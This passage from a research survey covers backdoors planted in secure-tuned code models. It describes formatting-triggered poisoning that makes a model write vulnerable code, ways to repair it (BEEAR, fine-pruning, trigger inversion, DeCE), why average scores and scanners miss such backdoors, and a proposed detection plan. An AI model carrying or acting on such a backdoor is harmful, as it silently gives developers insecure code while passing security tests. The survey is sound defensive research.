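Security instructions had almost no effect on the attack. When Tran and colleagues put advice such as "validate inputs" and "use trusted libraries" before each prompt, the attack success rate changed by no more than 0.4 percentage points for any flaw.

Further training did little more. Tran and colleagues tried to repair a backdoored version of CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat, a smaller model. In separate attempts, they fine-tuned it on 8,000 secure scripts, fine-tuned it on about 8,000 secure scripts formatted in five styles, including the trigger style, and applied BEEAR, a method designed to remove backdoors. The table shows how often the repaired models still wrote vulnerable code for triggered prompts.

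| Flaw | No repair | Secure scripts | Secure scripts in five styles | BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-20 | 97.6% | 97.8% | 88.6% | 93.4% |
| CWE-22 | 85.8% | 81.9% | 83.4% | 81.8% |
| CWE-78 | 90.7% | 82.3% | 82.3% | 87.8% |
| CWE-79 | 85.8% | 84.6% | 84.4% | 80.7% |
| CWE-89 | 72.4% | 60.2% | Not reported | 57.8% |

The backdoor survived training on scripts in five styles, even though that training included secure code in the trigger style. This result complicates the hypothesis about the missing trigger, but Tran and colleagues do not report how many of the scripts involved the targeted flaws. Security pairs in the trigger style would train against the backdoor more directly.

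The repairs also made some ordinary output less secure. After training on the five styles, the model's rate of CWE-20 flaws on prompts without the trigger rose from 2.8% to 20.5%. For CWE-78, the paper reports the same rise, from 22.3% to 41.6%, after each kind of fine-tuning, but the identical figures may be a copying error.

Hubinger and colleagues had found in 2024 that some backdoors in language models survived safety training.

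A simpler defence is to change the layout of the developer's code before the model sees it. Tran and colleagues altered up to five settings of the trigger style, which lowered the attack's success rate for CWE-20 from about 97% to about 91%. When they trained the backdoor on such variations, the rate stayed above 98%. Converting the code fully to another style might work better, since the attack rarely succeeded on prompts without the trigger style. But the defender would first have to suspect that formatting was the trigger.

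### Searching for the backdoor's effect inside the model

*BEEAR* (2024) describes a repair for instruction-tuned models that does not require any knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the observation that triggers tend to shift the model's internal vectors in roughly the same way for every prompt. The defender provides examples of unwanted and wanted behaviour, and then alternates between two steps:

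$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\, L(\text{unwanted behaviour} \mid x, \delta;\, \theta)$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \arg\min_{\theta}\, L(\text{wanted behaviour} \mid x, \delta^*;\, \theta)$$

$x$ is an ordinary prompt, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\delta$ is a shift added to the model's internal vectors. The upper line finds a shift that makes the model misbehave without any trigger. The lower line adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite the shift. If the real trigger causes a similar shift, this training should weaken the trigger's effect too.

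For a code model, the defender would need to specify which vulnerabilities count as unwanted. Pairs of vulnerable and secure code could serve as examples, but a flaw they don't cover might go unrepaired.

*Poison with Style* says in its discussion that the attack success rate after BEEAR is above 80% for every flaw, but its table shows 57.8% for SQL injection. Even for that flaw, BEEAR removed only about a fifth of the successful attacks. Tran and colleagues think BEEAR failed because formatting does not shift the model's internal vectors in one uniform way. When they plotted the vectors for triggered and ordinary prompts, the two groups overlapped in the early layers and separated only slightly in later ones.

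This explanation is plausible, but the plots come from the 32-billion-parameter model, while the BEEAR test used the 7-billion-parameter one. The model must also represent the trigger somewhere to respond to it, and a two-dimensional plot can hide differences spread over many dimensions.

Some newer repair studies include code backdoors that are easier to recognise. In *Patcher* (2026), a fixed phrase makes a code-completion model add instructions that delete files. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), the backdoored model adds one fixed line to the code it writes. Removing such behaviour would be weak evidence that a method can remove a subtle flaw that takes a different form in each program.

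*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) tests a backdoor closer to the kind that threatens secure-tuned models. The backdoor is trained on matched secure and insecure answers to the same programming questions, much like the pairs used in security tuning. An extra loss makes the model's internal vectors for triggered insecure code resemble those for secure code, so a repair cannot rely on an obvious difference between them.

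### Removing neurons that clean code does not use

Fine-pruning assumes that a backdoor depends on neurons that clean code hardly activates. The defender runs the model on clean programs, records how active each neuron is, deletes the least active ones, and then fine-tunes the model on clean code to restore the ability it lost. The defender does not need to know the trigger, but the clean programs must not contain it.

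The results on ordinary code models conflict:

- Schuster and colleagues deleted 80% of the units in the last layer of a poisoned GPT-2. The repair appeared to work against an attacker who had fine-tuned the finished model. But they note that even a 2.3% drop in accuracy, which they consider significant, is three times the average drop that the poisoning caused.
- Aghakhani and colleagues deleted 4% or 8% of the neurons in their poisoned CodeGen models, using 10,000 clean Python files for the repair. The attacks still partly worked, and the models became worse at general programming.
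- Rubel and colleagues also deleted 4% or 8%, but fine-tuned on 3 GB of clean code. This stopped every attack except one on password storage (CWE-916), which survived in a much weaker form. The models did as well as before on ordinary tasks, or slightly better.

The amount of clean code may explain why Rubel and colleagues had better results than Aghakhani and colleagues, although the attacks and models also differed. Rubel and colleagues warn that finding so much clean code is nearly as hard as finding clean data for the original training.

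Nobody has reported fine-pruning results for the formatting backdoor. A defender's clean code could easily happen to be in the trigger style, which would keep the backdoor's neurons active and protect them from deletion. In a secure-tuned model, fine-pruning might also delete neurons that the security training relies on, and fine-tuning on ordinary public code could bring old mistakes back. The defender would probably have to repeat the security training.

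### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's bad behaviour to an input that causes it. The group that developed KillBadCode also built an inversion method called EliBadCode. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*, tested it mostly on models that classify or search for code. Suppose a model $f$ labels programs as defective or sound. For each label $y$, the defender looks for the short piece of text $t$ that best makes the model give that label when added to clean programs $s$:

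$$t_y = \arg\min_{t}\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[L(f(s \oplus t),\, y)\big]$$

If one label is much easier to force than the others, it is probably the attacker's target, and the text that forces it should resemble the trigger.

Trying every combination of tokens is impossible, so EliBadCode narrows the search. It assumes that the trigger is part of a function or variable name and discards tokens that the programming language does not allow in names. For Java, this reduces one model's vocabulary from 50,265 tokens to 15,838, which cuts the number of possible five-token triggers by a factor of about 320.

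EliBadCode starts with a random five-token guess at the trigger and places it where changes to the program affect the model least, because a real trigger usually works anywhere, while text that merely confuses the model tends to work only in sensitive places. For up to 100 rounds, it tries replacement tokens that should lower the loss and keeps the best combination. It then tests deleting each token in turn and discards those whose removal hardly changes the loss.

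To remove the backdoor, the defender inserts the reconstructed trigger into some clean programs, labels them correctly and fine-tunes the model's last layer on them. This trains the model to ignore the trigger.

In defect detection, repair with a reconstructed trigger cut the success rate of an attack that used a fixed function name from 98–100% to 0.2–2.4%. For an attack that added a short text to existing names, the average success rate fell from 99.8% to 2.6%, while accuracy dropped by about 1.2 percentage points. Both attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on clean programs alone, so the reductions depended on the reconstructed trigger.

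EliBadCode was less effective against a trigger that varied from program to program. That attack still succeeded about 10% of the time in defect detection and 14–16% in copied-code detection. EliBadCode also needed full access to the model and at least 20 clean examples. On StarCoder, a code model with one billion weights, it reduced the success rate to between 3% and 5% in these two tasks.

Code generation is a harder problem because the defender must guess what the attacker wanted the model to produce. A defect detector has only two labels to try, while a code model can produce endless different programs. Pairs of secure and vulnerable code might help, since a defender could search for text that makes a secure-tuned model prefer the vulnerable half of many pairs at once. Even so, EliBadCode looks only for short names, so it could not reconstruct a trigger based on formatting.

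### Training losses that resist poison

Some defences try to stop the backdoor from forming during training. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proposed one called DeCE in *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*. They observed that models often learned the main patterns in the data before the backdoor. DeCE therefore gives less weight to training tokens to which the model still assigns a very low probability.

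It does this by mixing the model's prediction $p$ with the answer from the training data before computing the loss:

$$p' = \alpha^{e} p + (1-\alpha^{e})\, y'$$

Here $e$ is the number of the current pass through the data, $\alpha$ is a constant slightly below 1, and $y'$ is the training answer with a little probability spread over all other tokens. As training continues, $p'$ moves closer to the training answer, so a token that the model itself considers unlikely no longer produces a large loss. Without that spreading, the upward push on the training token's score is

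$$\frac{\alpha^{e}\, p\,(1-p)}{\alpha^{e} p + 1-\alpha^{e}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.99$, the researchers' default, it has these values:

| Probability of the training token | Ordinary loss | DeCE, second pass | DeCE, twentieth pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.004 |

Yang and colleagues tested DeCE on five models with between 125 and 350 million weights. The attacks made the models generate database code vulnerable to SQL injection, or put an infinite loop into repaired Java code. DeCE reduced the attack success rate to zero in 43 of 45 combinations of model, task and attack, and to 0.05% in the other two. Similarity to the reference answers fell by at most 3.7 points out of 100, but similarity does not measure whether the programs work.

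A defender can use DeCE without knowing the trigger, but must control the training, so DeCE cannot repair a backdoored model that someone has downloaded, which is the threat in *Poison with Style*. DeCE also relies on the attacker's code being unlikely at first and on the model learning it late. Aghakhani and colleagues saw the opposite pattern for path traversal, where the attack worked best after two training passes and then weakened.

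On security pairs, DeCE could hold back unfamiliar secure code more than familiar mistakes, although nobody has tested it in security training. SafeCoder usually makes two passes through the data. If a swapped pair promotes a vulnerable token that already has a probability of 5%, DeCE would reduce the push towards that token only from 0.95 to 0.68 on the second pass. If a correct pair teaches a rare secure function with a probability of 0.1%, the push on that pass would fall from 1.00 to 0.05.

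## Can testing reveal a tampered model?

Tests can reveal a tampered model, but a single average score usually can't. A backdoor may affect so few test prompts that its effect on the average can't be distinguished from random variation. Tools that check whether code is secure also give widely different results, which makes it hard to tell a tampered model from one whose security training worked badly.

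### Why an average score hides a backdoor

One of the backdoored models that Tran and colleagues trained wrote vulnerable code for 5.8% of prompts without the trigger style and 90.9% of prompts with it. Suppose that 2% of a tester's prompts happen to be in that style. The expected share of vulnerable programs is

$$0.98 \times 5.8\% + 0.02 \times 90.9\% \approx 7.5\%$$

The trigger adds only 1.7 percentage points. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in a measured rate, is almost as large. For 500 independent prompts it is

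$$\sqrt{\frac{0.075 \times 0.925}{500}} \approx 1.2\%$$

A second test with 500 new prompts could easily give 6% or 9%. The model's security rate would be about 92.5%, close to the 92.3% that SVEN's secure prefix achieved on different tasks, so the score would not look suspicious.

Many tests contain less information than this. The SVEN tests generated 25 programs for each task, and the programs for one task tend to be mostly secure or mostly vulnerable. If the correlation between them is 0.5, then 500 programs from 20 tasks are worth only about 38 independent ones:

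$$\frac{500}{1 + (25-1)\times 0.5} \approx 38$$

The standard error is then about 4.2 points, more than twice the effect of the trigger.

A larger test would help only a little. To detect a rise from 5.8% to 7.5% four times out of five, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester would need about 1,600 independent prompts and would have to know in advance what the rate is without the trigger. Sorting the results by style works far better, because ten of the original 500 prompts are in the trigger style and the model would write vulnerable code for about nine of them.

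Sorting can't help if the trigger never appears in the test. If one prompt in 10,000 contains it, a test with 500 prompts has a 95% chance of missing it.

### How far the checkers disagree

The January 2026 audit by Tessa and colleagues tested only altered prompts, so it can't show how often tampering goes unnoticed. But it does show how unreliable the tools for judging code are, and a tester looking for tampering would use the same tools.

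Tessa and colleagues tested SVEN's published prefixes and a published SafeCoder model based on CodeLlama-7B. They asked each for ten programs for each of 67 Python tasks from the CodeSecEval benchmark. The benchmark includes unit tests, which run a program on known inputs and check the results. These tests check both that the program works and that it avoids a particular flaw. The table gives shares of the 670 expected programs, so a missing program counts as a failure.

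| Result | SVEN | SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Model produced a program | 79.4% | 73.4% |
| Secure according to CodeQL | 66.3% | 64.8% |
| Secure according to Bandit | 61.2% | 54.6% |
| Secure according to GPT-4o | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| Secure and working according to unit tests | 5.8% | 3.0% |
| Program failed to run properly | 46.0% | 37.0% |

CodeQL passed about 11 times as many SVEN programs as the unit tests did, and about 22 times as many SafeCoder programs. Much of the gap comes from broken code, because a program that crashes before it reaches the database contains no SQL injection for CodeQL to find.

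Tessa and colleagues also report "consensus" rates of 7.0% for SVEN and 10.2% for SafeCoder. These should cover only programs that pass CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and the unit tests. Both rates exceed the unit-test rates, which is impossible because a program that passes all four checks has passed the unit tests. The consensus figures nearly match GPT-4o's, so they may come from that column by mistake. In the unit-test column, the secure, insecure and non-working programs add up to the share that each model produced. The separate figures for each tool are therefore better to use.

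Even the unit tests may be too strict. In the one test that Tessa and colleagues print, the model must load a login token with cPickle, a Python module that can run an attacker's code when it reads untrusted data. The test then supplies a token in JSON, which cPickle can't read. SVEN's program followed the instructions and failed with a decoding error. The program was also insecure, so failing it was right, but if other tasks have similar mismatches, the benchmark understates how often these models write working code.

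The checkers can also give conflicting results about whether a model has improved. When comments in the prompt told SafeCoder to skip security checks, CodeQL's security rate rose from 64.8% to 71.8%, partly because the model produced more programs, while the unit-test rate fell from 3.0% to 2.8%.

### Measuring security and function together

Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, proposed a measure that counts only programs that are both secure and correct. If a model writes $n$ programs for a prompt and $s$ of them pass the security checks and the unit tests, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen programs passes both is

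$$\text{secure-pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-s}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over the prompts. With $k = 1$ this is simply $s/n$, so a model with three such programs out of ten scores 30%.

The researchers also point out a problem with SVEN's security rate, which counts only distinct programs. If a model writes the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure program once, its security rate is 50%, although a programmer would get vulnerable code nine times out of ten. This could hide tampering, because a backdoored model may well repeat the flaw it learned.

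Fu and colleagues tested CodeGen-2.7B on CodeGuard+, their benchmark of 91 prompts covering 34 CWEs. They counted a program as secure only if neither CodeQL nor SonarQube found a flaw.

| Measure | CodeGen-2.7B alone | With SVEN's secure prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Security rate | 53.65% | 71.91% |
| Programs that work | 49.89% | 42.95% |
| Programs that work and are secure | 26.07% | 29.14% |

The prefix's advantage shrinks from 18 percentage points to three. On 11 of the 33 prompts about flaws in SVEN's training data, the prefix lowered the joint rate even though the security rate stayed the same or rose. In one cross-site scripting task, the security rate rose from 22.8% to 100%, while the joint rate fell from 18% to 4%. For another prompt, the model wrote only comments, which are secure but do nothing. *CoGate* (2026) makes the same criticism of security-only benchmarks, which remain a problem.

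A tampered model can't score well on a joint measure by writing broken code. But a low joint score is not evidence of tampering, since SVEN's genuine prefix also scores low.

The settings used to generate the code also affect test results. With beam sampling, which develops several possible programs at once and keeps the more promising ones, SVEN's joint rate rose from 29.14% to 36.30%, even though the model was unchanged. A tester who used different settings from the publisher could mistake a seven-point gap for damage to the model.

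### What reworded prompts show

SVEN's developers reported that the secure prefix withstood changes to the prompt. They took the prompt for one task, deleting a user's email subscriptions from a database, and changed it in 16 ways. They misspelled words, rephrased comments, replaced spaces with tabs, and in one case added an insecure function before the task. The security rate stayed at 100% throughout.

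Tessa and colleagues tested the secure prefix on SVEN's own test tasks, where it initially scored 93.7%. The score fell by 13 points when comments reversed the security advice, for example by telling the model to disable input validation, and by 9 points when the prompt was reworded as an informal question from a student.

These results are compatible because the two sets of prompts had different purposes. SVEN's developers mostly made harmless changes to a single SQL task, and the prefix works especially well on that type of flaw. Tessa and colleagues used GPT-4o to write their prompts, and for the student questions they told it to use wording that could plausibly lead a model to write vulnerable code. A simpler change, turning the remaining comment into a short question, lowered SVEN's score by only 2 points.

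SafeCoder was somewhat steadier, falling from 89.0% to 80.6% with the reversed comments and to 86.3% with the student questions. In their later position paper, Tessa and colleagues report the fall from 89.0% to 86.3% as a result for operating system command injection alone. The audit gives the same figures as overall rates, so the position paper's label is probably wrong, and the figures should not count as evidence about command injection.

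The reversed comments lowered the secure prefix's security rate but raised the vulnerable prefix's from 35.2% to 46.3%, so the gap between SVEN's two prefixes narrowed from about 58 points to 34. A swapped prefix would therefore be easier to detect with ordinary prompts than with these hostile ones.

The results also show that an untampered model can lose 13 points when prompted to write insecure code. A similar drop in a suspect model is therefore weak evidence of tampering, unless a trusted model does much better on the same prompts.

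### Scanning the code that the model writes

A developer who can't find a backdoor may still catch the code it produces. Scanning every generated program has one advantage over testing the model beforehand, which is that it checks the output from the developer's real prompts. If the developer's own formatting triggers the backdoor, the resulting code gets scanned even if nobody knows what the trigger is.

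Scanning the model's generated code with CodeQL would have worked well against the backdoors in *Poison with Style*, since the reported success rates count only flaws that CodeQL can detect. Scanning would work much less well against an attacker who planted a flaw that the developer's scanner didn't cover.

Security scanners vary widely in what they cover. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, applied SafeCoder to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and gave the model 1,140 Python tasks. On the same programs, the security rate was 98.8% according to CodeQL, 74.8% according to Bandit and 65.4% according to Bearer, another static analyser. Bearer's findings included 200 cases of weak or broken encryption.

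More alarms do not necessarily mean better detection, so Dai and colleagues manually checked a sample of programs from Mistral-7B with SVEN. They say they examined 44 programs, but the results in their table add up to 42, half of which were vulnerable.

| Checker | Vulnerable programs caught, out of 21 | Safe programs wrongly flagged, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
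| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 21 | 21 |

The two language models caught nearly all the vulnerable programs because they flagged almost every program they were given. Llama flagged all 42, so its results didn't help separate the vulnerable programs from the rest. Running all three analysers together would have caught at most 14 of the 21 vulnerable programs, even if each had caught different ones.

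The sample is small and contains no deliberately planted flaws, so these rates should not be applied directly to backdoors. But they do show that a clean scan is poor evidence that a program is secure. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) likewise treats CodeQL's results as a rough measure, and notes that CodeQL can miss flaws that depend on particular values or runtime behavior.

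According to the position paper by Tessa and colleagues, CodeQL found nothing in a SVEN program that loaded a login token with cPickle without checking who had sent it. They attribute this to an error-handling block that made CodeQL stop tracking the untrusted data. They say Bandit flagged the program, but the log printed in their earlier audit shows no alarm from Bandit.

Scanning is most useful as a last check when the developer also keeps the results. A single alarm is weak evidence about the model, but if one project or editor setup produces ten times as many alarms as the others, the developer has a reason to look for a trigger there.

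### A test plan for telling tampering from weakness

The following test plan is a proposal based on the errors and gaps in existing tests. No published study has tried a plan like it on a secure-tuned model that someone had deliberately tampered with.

The tester first needs a trusted reference model. Ideally, the tester trains it from the same base model, using security pairs that people have checked. If the base model is suspect, the reference should be trained from a different, trusted copy. The tester should use the same prompts, generation settings and checkers for the suspect model and the reference. The checkers will still make mistakes, but many will affect both models equally.

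A reference helps even with average scores. In the example at the start of this section, the backdoored model wrote vulnerable code 7.5% of the time, compared with 3.4% for the original model. With 500 independent prompts for each, the difference is nearly three times its standard error, so the tester would probably notice it. But more than half of the difference comes from ordinary prompts, on which the backdoored model is only slightly worse. The tester would know that the models differ, but not whether one has a backdoor.

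A few new flaws are also normal in models that nobody has tampered with. Dai and colleagues tested four methods for making code more secure and found that, averaged across the methods, 4.1% of the base models' secure programs became insecure on one benchmark and 6.9% on another.

Separate results for each CWE show whether the damage is concentrated in a few flaws. If a test covers nine flaws equally and poisoned pairs lower the security rate for one of them from 95% to 30%, the overall rate falls by only about seven points. The tester might blame that on weak training, but the 65-point drop for the one flaw would be hard to overlook.

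Prompts in varied code styles can expose a backdoor that depends on formatting. Tran and colleagues tried five common Python styles as triggers, and all of them worked. YAPF, the most distinctive, produced the largest gap between triggered and ordinary prompts. Testers should therefore write each task in several styles and compare the results, which should be similar if nobody has tampered with the model.

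Testing five flaws in six layouts, including one with no particular style, gives 30 groups. Suppose the tester uses ten different prompts in each group and investigates any group with at least four vulnerable programs. If 5.8% of programs are normally vulnerable, the chance of at least one false alarm across the 30 groups is about 5%. The test would almost certainly catch a backdoor that works 90.9% of the time, and it uses 300 prompts instead of the 1,600 needed for an average score.

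Weaker backdoors take more prompts to detect. The SQL injection backdoor succeeded on 35.3% of triggered real code, and a tester using ten prompts per group would miss it about half the time. With 30 prompts per group and a threshold of seven vulnerable programs, the tester would catch it about 94% of the time.

The plan's last step is to run the generated programs in an isolated environment on both ordinary and hostile inputs. For SQL injection, a test could submit a name containing a quotation mark and some SQL, then check that the program returns no one else's records. Because this checks what the program does, it can catch a flaw that an analyser has no rule for. Running the programs also exposes those that look secure because they do nothing.

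The pattern of results should then suggest an explanation:

| Suspect model compared with the reference | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Slightly less secure for most flaws and in every style | Weak training or different settings |
| Much less secure for one flaw, in every style | Poisoned, incorrect or missing security pairs for that flaw |
| Much less secure in one style, with programs that still work | A backdoor triggered by formatting |
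| Much less secure for most flaws in SVEN's training data, with programs that still work | A swapped prefix |
| Few alarms from analysers but many programs that fail | Broken code, which says little about security |

The second pattern is the hardest to interpret, because a rare flaw with only one or two training pairs could produce it without an attacker. The tester would have to check the labels on those pairs. A model that shows none of these patterns could still have a backdoor, because varying the layout would not reveal a trigger hidden in a comment or a variable name.
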